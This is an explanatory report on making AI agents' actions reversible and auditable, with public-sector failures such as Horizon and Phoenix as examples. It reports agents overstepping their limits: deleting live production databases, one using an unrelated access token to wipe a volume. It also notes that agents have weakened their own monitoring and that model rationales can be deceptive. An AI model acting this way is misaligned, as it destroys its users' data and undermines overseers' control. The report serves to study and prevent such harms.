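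A single label per tool can also mislead because the effect depends on how the agent uses the tool. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which had been working directly on the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a seemingly harmless command that compares two database designs. The command first empties the scratch database it uses, and the agent had given it the live database's address instead. This wiped all 22 tables, and the developer had to rebuild the site from backups and other sources. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier checks a call's arguments for some tools, but someone has to have foreseen the dangerous case and written a rule for it.

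The same action can also be reversible in one browser or website and destructive in another. Browser tests checked whether unsaved text in a web form came back after the tab was closed and reopened. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons, was lost in all three.

The registry's ratings are drafts that AI helped write. Only one person, the coauthor Sufi, reviewed a sample of them, and 139 of Sufi's 148 ratings began as AI suggestions, which Sufi approved in batches. Even so, only 75 of the 148 matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were laxer. Agreement was lowest for the restorable class, where Sufi kept one of the 31 tools and moved the other 30 to stricter classes. Nobody knows which set of ratings is closer to the truth, so the 51% match doesn't measure accuracy. The review does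 suggest that "we can put it back exactly" is the easiest claim to overstate, because it depends on assumptions about who has seen the change and who is allowed to reverse it.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

To see where such classes would have stopped an agent, Waghmare and Sufi took recorded runs from two existing benchmarks and worked out which calls, under each rule, would have needed a person's approval. They did not rerun any agents. One benchmark plants malicious instructions in the data that an agent reads, and the other simulates customer service. All 2,158 runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by late 2026.

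The researchers could trace a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. A simple rule that requires confirmation before anything is written would have paused 18 of those actions. Their own rule, which also treats a call as irreversible if it could send out data the agent has already read, would have paused all 29. The 11 extra cases all came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. That is reasonable, since an agent can send a secret to a site's owner by putting it in the address of the page it requests. But the rule's advantage depends entirely on this choice, and when the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, it would have paused only 18.

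The classes did not reduce the number of interruptions. In 1,209 harmless runs, the new rule would have required approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for the simple one. Saving copies of files beforehand, so that some edits became restorable, would have removed only one of those approvals. Hardly any of the harmless work in these benchmarks involved changing private files, where a saved copy helps.

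### Building undo in beforehand

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, takes the snapshot approach further. Before the system overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component outside the agent's reach saves a complete copy that a user can restore with one command. This separation addresses the most obvious weakness of snapshots. Fokou's principle is that no action within the system's own domain is truly irreversible, but by default the system keeps only 100 snapshots, for up to 30 days. At those settings, if an agent overwrote 400 case files in one night, the system would have copies of at most 100 of them. Fokou acknowledges that snapshots can't cover sent emails or changes in other organisations' systems, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

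*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) addresses a different problem, that of users who change their minds while an agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that have an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. The reversibility ratio of a task is the share of the agent's available tools that fall into the first two classes. For example, if an agent has five tools that read data, one that edits drafts, one that sends email and one that makes payments, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75.

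They argue that this ratio limits how well any agent can adapt, because a better model cannot undo a settled payment, and that only different tools or a different order of work can help. The argument has some merit, but ordering the work well is itself a skill, and a more capable agent may be better at leaving the payment until last.

The ratio is also a poor guide to what an agent will do. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps contains on average at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs, or at least five for 20 steps and a ratio of 0.75. This holds only if the agent uses its email and payment tools at least in proportion to their number. An agent that reads 19 records and sends one email has taken only one such action in 20 steps.

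In the experiments, the user's change of mind always contradicted a step the agent had already taken and could compensate for. The method kept everything before the earliest conflicting step, undid or compensated for the rest, and replanned from there. On DeepSeek-V3 it discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over, and a language model rated the results about equally (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5). Selective undoing can save a lot of work, but the tools were simulated, so the experiments cannot show whether a real caterer would accept a cancellation or a real guest would notice a correction.

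The two schemes classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because the recipient has read it. A correction may be enough for a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo a leak of medical details. Any figure for the share of irreversible actions depends on how a scheme classifies cases like these.

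### How often agents act irreversibly

The best-known estimate, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), is that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. This corresponds to roughly 8,000 calls in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call from the surrounding context.

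The estimate covers one company's customers from late 2025 to early 2026. The company's researchers could not read the underlying data themselves for privacy reasons, and they could not tell real actions from tests. If many were tests, the true share of consequential actions is lower. However, judging each call in isolation undercounts consequential actions, because two calls that look harmless can together leak data, as when an agent reads a private record and then opens a web address that contains it.

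Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version history is routine and most work happens in files. A public agency's work is different. If a benefits agent reads 20 records and then sends one letter, the letter accounts for close to 5% of its calls.

The share of an agent's actions that are irreversible also depends on how many actions it takes in total. Agents read far more than they write, so an agent that checks every record twice will show a lower share even if it sends just as many letters. The number of irreversible actions per case or per day is a better measure of an office's exposure.

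At a rate of 0.8%, an office whose agents make 50,000 calls a day would have 400 irreversible actions daily. If 1% of those were mistakes, the office would make four mistakes a day that nobody could undo, or about 1,000 in a working year. The risk can also be high within a single long task. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. In practice, irreversible calls cluster, so many tasks will contain none and a few will contain many, but the calculation shows how a low rate per call can still create a substantial risk over a long task. Such delegation is growing. In a later study of usage up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub software projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

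### When agents delete live data

Deleted databases are the best-documented accidents of this kind. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website on Amazon Web Services (AWS). He chose to run it on the same infrastructure as his online course platform, DataTalks.Club, against Claude's advice, according to Tom's Hardware. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete, Fortune (2026) reported. It destroyed the live course platform, including the database and its recovery snapshots.

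Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes upgrading to a more expensive support plan at about midnight to get a faster answer. Half an hour later, AWS confirmed that it still had a snapshot. By ten the next evening, its staff had restored everything, including 1,943,200 rows in one table of course answers. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection and set up separate backups.

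The deletion at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was faster and the recovery messier. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment. According to the founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway, the hosting company. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The volume held the live data, which was gone within nine seconds.

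Two of the undo methods described earlier were in place but failed. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but a request sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway also kept the customer's backups in the same volume as the data, and the newest copy PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

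Railway did have another copy, because it keeps offsite backups in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has asked for them (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS had been running on the old backup, so it presumably still had to combine the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered over the weekend. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

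Another Railway customer had been less fortunate eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume with the same kind of request and asked whether Railway had any copy. The post does not mention an agent. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If the offsite backups also covered that volume, the different outcomes may have depended less on technology than on how hard Railway looked for a copy.

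At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the data survived because the provider held a copy that the agent could not reach with the credentials it was using. Neither customer could restore that copy alone, so both deletions count as hard to recover in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, even though everything apparently came back. An office that wants better odds needs to keep its own copy under separate credentials and practise restoring it.

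In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relayed an account from the newspaper Aftonbladet. Aftonbladet's sources said that an agent with access to the production server had deleted a finished season of the competition show *The Challenge*. The Swedish broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. The edit was lost because the backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the whole season again by hand.

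## Audit trails: reconstructing what a system did

Staff need an audit trail as well as a copy of the old ledger to correct 400 wrongly cut benefit payments. A good audit trail also lets each family with access to it check the office's account of what happened.

### What an adequate record contains

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose that the record of an agent's action link the original request to the permission, policy, tool call, data touched, time and any checks. Much of this applies to older software too. The table illustrates such a record with a single payment from the benefits office.

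| Element | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The tax record and case notes as the agent read them | Staff can't tell bad data from bad reasoning |
| Rule and model version | The benefit formula, the model and its instructions | Staff can't find other cases with the same defect |
| Action | Payment lowered from £120 to £90 | Staff don't know which amount to put back |
| Authority | The manager's request and the permission that covered it | Nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its remit |
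| Time | When the agent read the data and when the cut took effect | The order of events is unclear |
| Later changes | Each correction, with the name of whoever made it | An altered figure looks like the original |
| Protection | A copy that neither the agent nor the office can rewrite | Outsiders have to take the office's word |

An audit trail must keep the inputs the agent used at the time. If the tax office corrects a record in March, investigators can't use the corrected version to explain what an agent did in January.

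A common way to protect a log is a hash chain. For each new entry, a program computes a short fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint: hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁). Changing even one character of an entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so an outside body, such as an auditor, should hold a recent fingerprint for comparison. The chain protects an entry only after the system has written it, so it would not reveal that an accounting system had recorded a loss that never happened.

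### Horizon's false losses

Sub-postmasters run post office branches as contractors. Horizon, a computer system built by a company that later became part of Fujitsu, kept each branch's accounts and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The Post Office began installing it in branches in about September 1999 and finished by early 2002, according to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025).

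Suppose a sub-postmaster counts £4,000 in cash when Horizon shows that she should have £6,000. Either £2,000 is missing or Horizon's figure is wrong. The Post Office treated such shortfalls as real losses and held sub-postmasters liable for them under their contracts. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*, sub-postmasters could go back through the entries in paper accounts, but without that chain of evidence many found it nearly impossible to prove that a loss was not their fault.

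Some Fujitsu employees knew before the roll-out that Horizon could show losses that had not happened. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. The Post Office still maintained that the data was always accurate. Its replacement for Horizon, Horizon Online, introduced in 2010, occasionally had the same kind of fault. Sub-postmasters complained almost from the beginning and formed a campaign group in 2009. About 555 of them sued, and in 2019 Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main arguments in two judgments.

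By then the Post Office had spent years prosecuting people for theft, fraud and false accounting under its own powers, without the police. Counts of the convictions vary, partly because other authorities also prosecuted. Computer Weekly puts the Post Office's own prosecutions at more than 700. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, of which 50 to 60 did not end in a conviction. The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015. The inquiry estimates that courts acquitted about 7.5% of those prosecuted.

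Many thousands more were held responsible for losses that did not exist. In 2025 the redress schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute, so the courts did not have to reopen them one by one. Reviews of about 100 further prosecutions brought by the benefits department were still moving slowly in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

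### Who could change the accounts and who could check them

The prosecutions rested on the inference that if Horizon was sound and showed a shortfall, somebody in the branch must have taken the money or made a mistake. This inference fails if the software has faults, and is weaker if somebody outside the branch can change the figures.

In his December 2019 judgment on the reliability of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu's support staff could insert, edit or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the first version of Horizon, each branch stored its transactions on its own machines and exchanged copies with central servers, so an entry that staff inserted centrally would reach the branch's accounts. Staff could even make some insertions look as if they had come from the branch. In Horizon Online, the accounts were in a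 central database that staff with special permissions could edit. The Post Office had denied for years that any of this was possible.

A support team may well need such access to repair faults, and the fact that it had access does not show that it caused any particular shortfall. To rule out the support team as the cause, an investigator would need a log of what its staff had changed. According to the judgment, until 2015 the logs for Horizon Online's most privileged users recorded when they logged on and off, but not what they did.

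Fujitsu kept a fuller archive of counter transactions, and the Post Office could order extracts from it, at extra cost once it had used up a yearly allowance. Sub-postmasters could not order extracts, even though the data might have cleared them. They had only the reports on their own terminals, which went back a few weeks. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it criticised the Post Office for prosecuting many people without obtaining the archived data or disclosing it to them.

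Records of older systems can disappear altogether. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which also produced false figures. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that when he first raised this, the Post Office replied that it had no information about the program, and campaigners had to piece together how it worked from people who came forward (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

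Reconstructing what happened with Horizon has been slow, even for an inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence. The inquiry's summary, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), reports 226 hearing days, 298 witnesses and about 274,600 documents. The first volume covers the human impact and redress, while later volumes will cover the detailed evidence on who knew what. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the other five volumes would appear together and were still some months away, partly because he must first let the people he criticises respond.

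### The presumption that computers work

Under English law, prosecutors once had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on a document it produced. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail merely because the evidence did not meet this technical requirement. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the rule, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

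Courts then fell back on an older common-law presumption. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the classic wording, under which courts "will presume that mechanical instruments were in order" unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant can in principle rebut it by producing such evidence.

For the sub-postmaster with the £2,000 shortfall, this meant the prosecution could rely on Horizon's figure without proving that Horizon worked. She had to find a fault in a national computer system using a few weeks of reports from her own branch. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters could not see the faults and that the Post Office did not disclose what would have revealed them. Jo Hamilton, one of the 39 people whose convictions the court quashed in 2021, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the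 computer was working.

Thimbleby explains in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption does speed up cases and spare courts a technical examination of every system. Phone and card payment records appear in many trials, and few defendants dispute them. If prosecutors had to prove the reliability of each record, trials would take longer and guilty defendants would have more technicalities to exploit.

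In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the rule. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE supported an amendment to set admissibility requirements for computer evidence (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). A redrafted version came before the Lords on 10 March. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence when nobody challenged it, when nobody reasonably could, or when the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the worry about phone records, because prosecutors would have to prove reliability only when someone reasonably challenged the evidence.

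Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, argued that stricter rules were workable. He said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a statutory process for authenticating evidence, yet their criminal courts still function. According to Parallel Parliament, he had the impression that the minister wanted to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. The amendment's sponsor withdrew it, and the bill became law on 8 May without it (UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026)), so the presumption survived.

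Procedural rules may not be enough to remove the presumption. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which remains a question for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, the rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system but could not abolish the presumption.

Better disclosure would still help. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how somebody harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Her question also applies to the withdrawn amendment, because a defendant who has never seen the error logs may struggle to make even a reasonable challenge.

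AI makes the presumption harder to defend. An accounting program that works properly should give the right total, but a language model can run as its developers intended and still state something false. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the ministry's call for evidence, want developers and prosecutors to bear the burden of proving reliability. They also want prosecutors to acknowledge that the errors of probabilistic systems can help clear a defendant.

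### What a log of tool calls leaves out

A log of an agent's tool calls typically records the name of each tool, the inputs the agent supplied, the result and the time. The benefits agent's log might show that it read a tax record at 10:02, opened a case file at 10:03 and lowered a payment from £120 to £90 at 10:04.

That entry lets staff put the £120 back, but it doesn't show why the agent settled on £90. The agent may have spread a yearly income evenly over the year, as Robodebt did, but that calculation would have happened inside the model between tool calls, so the entry wouldn't show it. Shi and DiFranzo point to similar gaps in the record of a sent message. The log may prove that the agent sent the message but not show which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted it, whether it contained private data or who could retract it.

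An auditor of a fixed-rule program can run the saved inputs through the saved version and should get the same answer. A language model may answer differently the second time, and its supplier may have withdrawn the version that made the decision. The organisation using the model should therefore save everything the model received, including its instructions and the documents it retrieved. Even then, a rerun can show only what the model tends to do with that material, not why it made the original decision.

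If staff ask the agent for its reasons, it will usually give a fluent answer, but it composes that answer from the text still available to it and has no dependable memory of the computation that produced £90. It may well give the reason a competent caseworker would have had. The notes that many models write while they work are somewhat better evidence, since later steps can depend on them, but they too can leave out whatever determined the result. Passi and Singh warn that such rationales are often inaccurate, incomplete or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect. An auditor can use them as leads but should check them against the tool calls and the data.

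Agents have also sometimes weakened the monitoring around them, so an office should keep its logs where the agent can't change them.

### Scientists auditing agents' work

The biologists and computer scientists whom Passi and Singh observed were well placed to audit the agents' work. They wrote the tasks themselves, knew the accepted method for each, and examined the outputs, traces and logs after the agents had finished. That is how they caught the agent that had used one fly to represent a whole group.

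In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, described a mistake that can happen when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. An agent that overlooks this difference can shift every label by one video frame, even though the code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

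Ryo did his own checks with plots instead of reading everything. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks, and drew a line on a graph at the speed that separates the two labels. Someone glancing at these plots can see that an analysis has gone badly wrong, but may miss a shift of one frame.

Reading every log in full would rarely be practical. Passi and Singh cite a study that asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take a reviewer half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If a benefits office handled 1,000 cases a day with logs that long, reading them would take about 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time staff. The relevant information is often scattered among plans,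 tool calls and the agent's memory, so a reviewer who reads every word may still not learn why the agent changed its approach.

An office could instead read the full records for a sample of cases and run targeted checks on every case. The benefits office might automatically compare the period each income figure covers with the period of the claim. That would catch a yearly figure used in a fortnightly calculation without anyone reading the agent's reasoning. But somebody has to know the work well enough to think of the check.

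An office that buys its agent from a supplier may also lack the right to see the logs. Passi and Singh advise organisations to adopt an agent only if they have access to the relevant logs, independent assessment and clear rules on how long the supplier keeps data. They also want reportable incidents to include cases where an agent used a wrong method, even without a security breach. If an agent reached the right payment by copying last month's figure, that would count as an incident before it harmed anyone.

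### A right to challenge each action

Records for developers are much more common than ways for affected people to use them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation and governance frameworks. They found that 37 gave a clear account of monitoring or activity traces, two of recovery or rollback, and one of a way to challenge an action. That last document described contestable AI in general, not a running agent.

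These counts don't show how rare the safeguards are in practice, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail and relied on one main coder to rate them. Companies may also have complaint procedures that they describe elsewhere, though people harmed by an agent can't use procedures they have no way of finding.

They propose attaching the right of challenge to the record of the action. Each consequential action would have an identifier that the affected person could quote, even if somebody else had set the agent to work. In the benefits office, the letter announcing the cut to £90 might carry a reference number. When the family quoted it, the office would have to find the record, explain which policy and authority the agent had relied on, name whoever was responsible for the review, and say what remedies were available. The family would not need access to the agent's software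 or original instructions.

Each party would see a different view of the same record. A developer might need the full sequence of tool calls, and an auditor the model version and the permissions. The family would see only what concerned them. These separate views reduce the risk that a complete record of a caseworker's day or a claimant's medical history becomes a means of surveillance. Shi and DiFranzo would also limit how long organisations keep the data, but preserve the relevant part once a dispute begins. A short limit is risky because a family may not discover an error until months later.

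Nobody has yet tested whether people would use such a right successfully. Like the appeals against Robodebt, the right depends on individuals coming forward, and an agency can lose case after case without changing its method. The identifier would be more useful if it also led to the rule and model version behind the decision. When one family won, the office could then search for everyone else the same defect might have affected, without waiting for them to complain.

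A common objection to record-keeping is that a log helps only after the harm. It won't stop the agent from cutting a payment, and a family may miss its rent before anyone reads the entry. Shi and DiFranzo add that detailed logs can become a substitute for accountability if an organisation points to them while leaving users to find mistakes they can no longer prevent. The objection is sound for irreversible actions. If the agent emails a claimant's medical details to her landlord, even an excellent log can only show who leaked them, so logging doesn't justify letting an agent send such messages without approval.

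For many other actions, though, the worst harm comes well after the error. A false shortfall on a Horizon screen did little damage in its first hour. The damage grew over the following months as the Post Office demanded money and took people to court. A record that the sub-postmaster could obtain and a judge could test might have stopped it at any of those stages. Reversal also depends on records, because staff need the old amounts and the families' names before they can restore anything.

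## Manual fallback: doing the work without the system

When staff at the benefits office find the 400 wrongly cut payments, they will probably want to switch the agent off until they understand what it did. But new cases will keep arriving and claimants will still need their money on Friday, so the office can leave the agent off only if people can do its work.

Suppose the office receives 1,000 cases a day and has to work without the agent for two weeks. A caseworker can process 20 cases a day by hand, so keeping up would take 50 caseworkers. The office has kept only ten, who process 200 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 800 a day and reaches 8,000 after ten working days. If the office then finds enough people to process 1,200 cases a day, only 200 a day come off the backlog, so clearing it takes another 40 working days and the delays last ten weeks in total.

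### The parts of a fallback

The office needs five things to work without the agent:

- People: enough staff who know how to do the work.
- Records: files that staff can open and change while the agent is off.
- Authority: the legal power to decide a case, and software that accepts the decision.
- A working process: an older system, a spreadsheet or a set of forms that can turn a decision into a payment.
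- Practice: recent experience of doing all this under normal time pressure.

The office can lose any of these without noticing, because none matters much while the agent works, but losing one can make the others useless. Fifty skilled caseworkers can do little if the case files open only through the agent's software, and a complete set of paper forms doesn't help if nobody remembers how to treat a self-employed claimant's income.

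Canada's federal pay system, Phoenix, shows that staff can be at work and still lack the access they need to do their jobs. After the launch, officials discovered that entering certain data while the system was calculating pay caused errors, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). They therefore locked pay advisers out of parts of Phoenix for about five of every ten working days, so even advisers who knew how to fix a paycheque had to wait.

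In Australian aged care, assessors enter information about an older person's needs into a government tool that works out how much support the person should receive. In 2026, staff reportedly lacked the authority to override its results. If an applicant has to request a formal review to correct a mistake, the decision passes to someone who knows the case less well than the assessor, and people who don't request a review keep the wrong result.

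### How Canada removed its pay advisers

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes two concurrent projects under the federal procurement department, one to replace the software and another to move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

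Pay advisers enter changes such as promotions and parental leave, answer employees' questions and correct mistakes. The government cut about 1,200 adviser posts in the 46 departments and created 460 in Miramichi, along with 90 support posts. The other 55 departments kept their roughly 800 advisers. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer advisers.

The plan relied on advisers becoming much more productive. An adviser had typically handled the files of 184 employees. Officials expected this to reach 200 in Miramichi and 400 once Phoenix was running, which would let 460 advisers handle all 184,000 employees of the 46 departments. By July 2015, with hiring complete and the old software still in use, each adviser could manage only about 150. At that rate the work would have needed more than 1,200 advisers, about as many as the government had removed. Phoenix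 executives knew about the shortfall, but they neither hired more advisers nor lowered their expectations, and they sent Miramichi the remaining 92,000 files.

Meanwhile they were cutting the software. In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Rather than ask for more money, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay processing, which departments needed whenever they entered a change late. They also shortened the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two.

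The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions the department had identified as necessary to launch Phoenix. Thirty were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and nobody had tested them again. The department never tested Phoenix as a whole. It had planned a pilot with one department to try the live system while the old one still paid employees. The executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and they had no time to reschedule without delaying the launch.

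### No way back

The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the first wave. The plan mostly covered a complete breakdown and included little guidance for what to do if Phoenix kept running but paid people wrongly, as it soon did. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff dealt with the problem. The plan did not name the people responsible or explain how they would solve problems, and nobody had tested it.

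Fourteen departments and agencies, some of them among the largest, raised serious concerns with the executives in January 2016. On 11 February, Gartner, which the Treasury Board Secretariat had hired as a consultant, recommended starting with a few departments with simple pay and keeping the old pay system running in parallel in case Phoenix failed. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, the executives did not consider Gartner's findings before the launch and told their deputy minister that everything was ready. Thirty-four departments moved to Phoenix on 24 February and the other 67 on 21 April.

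By then, the loss of staff had become an argument for going ahead. At a January briefing, officials told senior colleagues that a delay was risky because they lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system running. An IBM representative gave a similar account to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance. In its report, *The Pay Problem* (2018), he recalls that IBM warned officials the software was not ready, but that they insisted on finishing by April because the advisers had already received notice. Carla Qualtrough, the minister responsible for Phoenix in 2018, told the same committee that there had been no system to stay with: "We didn't have people to run the system."

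That may overstate how hard it was to go back to the old system, which was still paying staff in the 67 departments of the second wave until April 2016. Jean Goulet, who led the audit, told the senators that going back might have been possible for a while, though the auditors had not checked. The software was still available for two months, but too few people remained to operate it for everyone.

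The shortened gap between the waves probably did a lot of damage. The department took four months to recognise that the pay problems were serious, but the second wave began after two months. In May 2016 the minister told Parliament of only 77 unresolved complaints. In July the deputy minister, Marie Lemay, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (2016) that about 80,000 employees were missing some kind of supplementary pay. With the original seven-month gap, the second wave would not have started until late September, and officials would have had those figures in time to stop it. Lemay disagreed, arguing that working with two systems at once was confusing because employees moved between departments, and that going on to the second wave had been necessary.

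### Wrong pay for half the workforce

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found pay errors for 30% of the employees it sampled in April 2016 and 51% a year later. At the end of June 2017, the government owed 51,000 people a total of C$228 million and had overpaid another 59,000 by a total of C$295 million.

The number of outstanding requests for changes or corrections in Miramichi rose from about 95,600 just before the launch, already twice as many as a year earlier, to 494,500 by June 2017. Some concerned only a new address, but more than half involved sums above C$100. The department eventually hired, reassigned or planned to add about 1,400 people across government to deal with the problems, more than the number of adviser posts it had cut.

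The senators heard about an employee who returned from five months of disability leave and received no pay for the first two months. Her pay then arrived in irregular amounts, along with repeated demands to return overpayments. A new father went whole pay periods without money and spent 15 months sorting out his finances.

A comparison of two departments suggests how much pay advisers mattered. Correctional Service Canada, which runs the federal prisons, laid off all its pay advisers when the work moved to Miramichi, and Phoenix paid more than two-thirds of its 18,000 employees incorrectly. Statistics Canada kept its advisers in six regional offices, and about 20% of its 7,500 employees had a pay problem. Its officials credited the lower figure partly to the advisers' knowledge. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because prison officers work shifts with complicated rules that Phoenix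 could not process automatically. But Statistics Canada's pay was also complicated, because its staff belonged to five unions with 11 collective agreements.

Statistics Canada had also kept its older pay system, and used it instead of Phoenix to pay the temporary workers on the 2016 census. It could do this because it had both the software and people who could use it.

### Phoenix in 2026

Ten years after the launch, the government is still working through the errors. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports more than 233,000 overdue pay transactions at the end of September 2025, affecting over 133,000 employees. Two-thirds had been waiting more than a year and 7% more than six years.

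The backlog has kept shrinking since. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for the department's appearance before Parliament, lists 206,000 transactions waiting on 25 March 2026, including 74,000 that were still on time and 92,000 that were more than a year old. The department's counts are lower than the auditors', with about 186,000 overdue in late September 2025, so the two series should not be combined. In the four weeks to 25 March, staff processed 79,000 transactions by hand and automation handled 25,000, so people still do about three-quarters of the work, although automating it was supposed to justify cutting their jobs.

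The department reports that pay was 98.4% accurate at the end of 2025, while the auditors cite a finding that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay during 2024–25. These figures may be compatible. If each of 26 paycheques a year has a 1.6% chance of being wrong, about a third of employees will have at least one wrong paycheque. The error rate per paycheque is useful for running a payroll, but the chance of being paid incorrectly during the year matters more to employees who rely on that pay.

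The government spent at least C$3.5 billion on Phoenix between 2017 and June 2025, according to CP24's *Federal government moving ahead with new pay system to replace Phoenix* (2025). That equals 50 years of the expected savings, although some of the money would have gone on paying staff under any system. The preliminary estimate for its replacement, Dayforce, is another C$4.2 billion, excluding departments' own costs of moving to it.

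The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) accepts the consultants Goss Gilroy's conclusion that the Phoenix project "reduced capacity too early". This time, according to the strategy, staff are comparing Dayforce's results with those of Phoenix for the same employees and pay periods, and they will keep the data in Phoenix until every department has moved. The first three organisations are due to switch in 2027–28.

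In January 2026 the department moved the end of the transition from 2034 to 2031, partly to limit the cost and complexity of running the old and new systems together. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada warns that this leaves less time to test Dayforce and clear the backlog, so old errors could move into the new system. Like the Phoenix executives before them, the project's managers are under pressure to shorten the overlap, though they have more years to work with.

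### Queensland Health's ageing payroll

Queensland Health, an Australian state government department, had a similar payroll failure six years before Phoenix. In March 2010 it switched to a new payroll system for 78,000 employees, and many soon received the wrong pay. A Commission of Inquiry under the former judge Richard Chesterman reported on the failure in 2013.

Officials had approved the launch although they knew of unresolved defects. An important reason was their fear that if they waited, the old payroll system, LATTICE, might fail and leave hospital staff unpaid. Its supplier no longer supported it.

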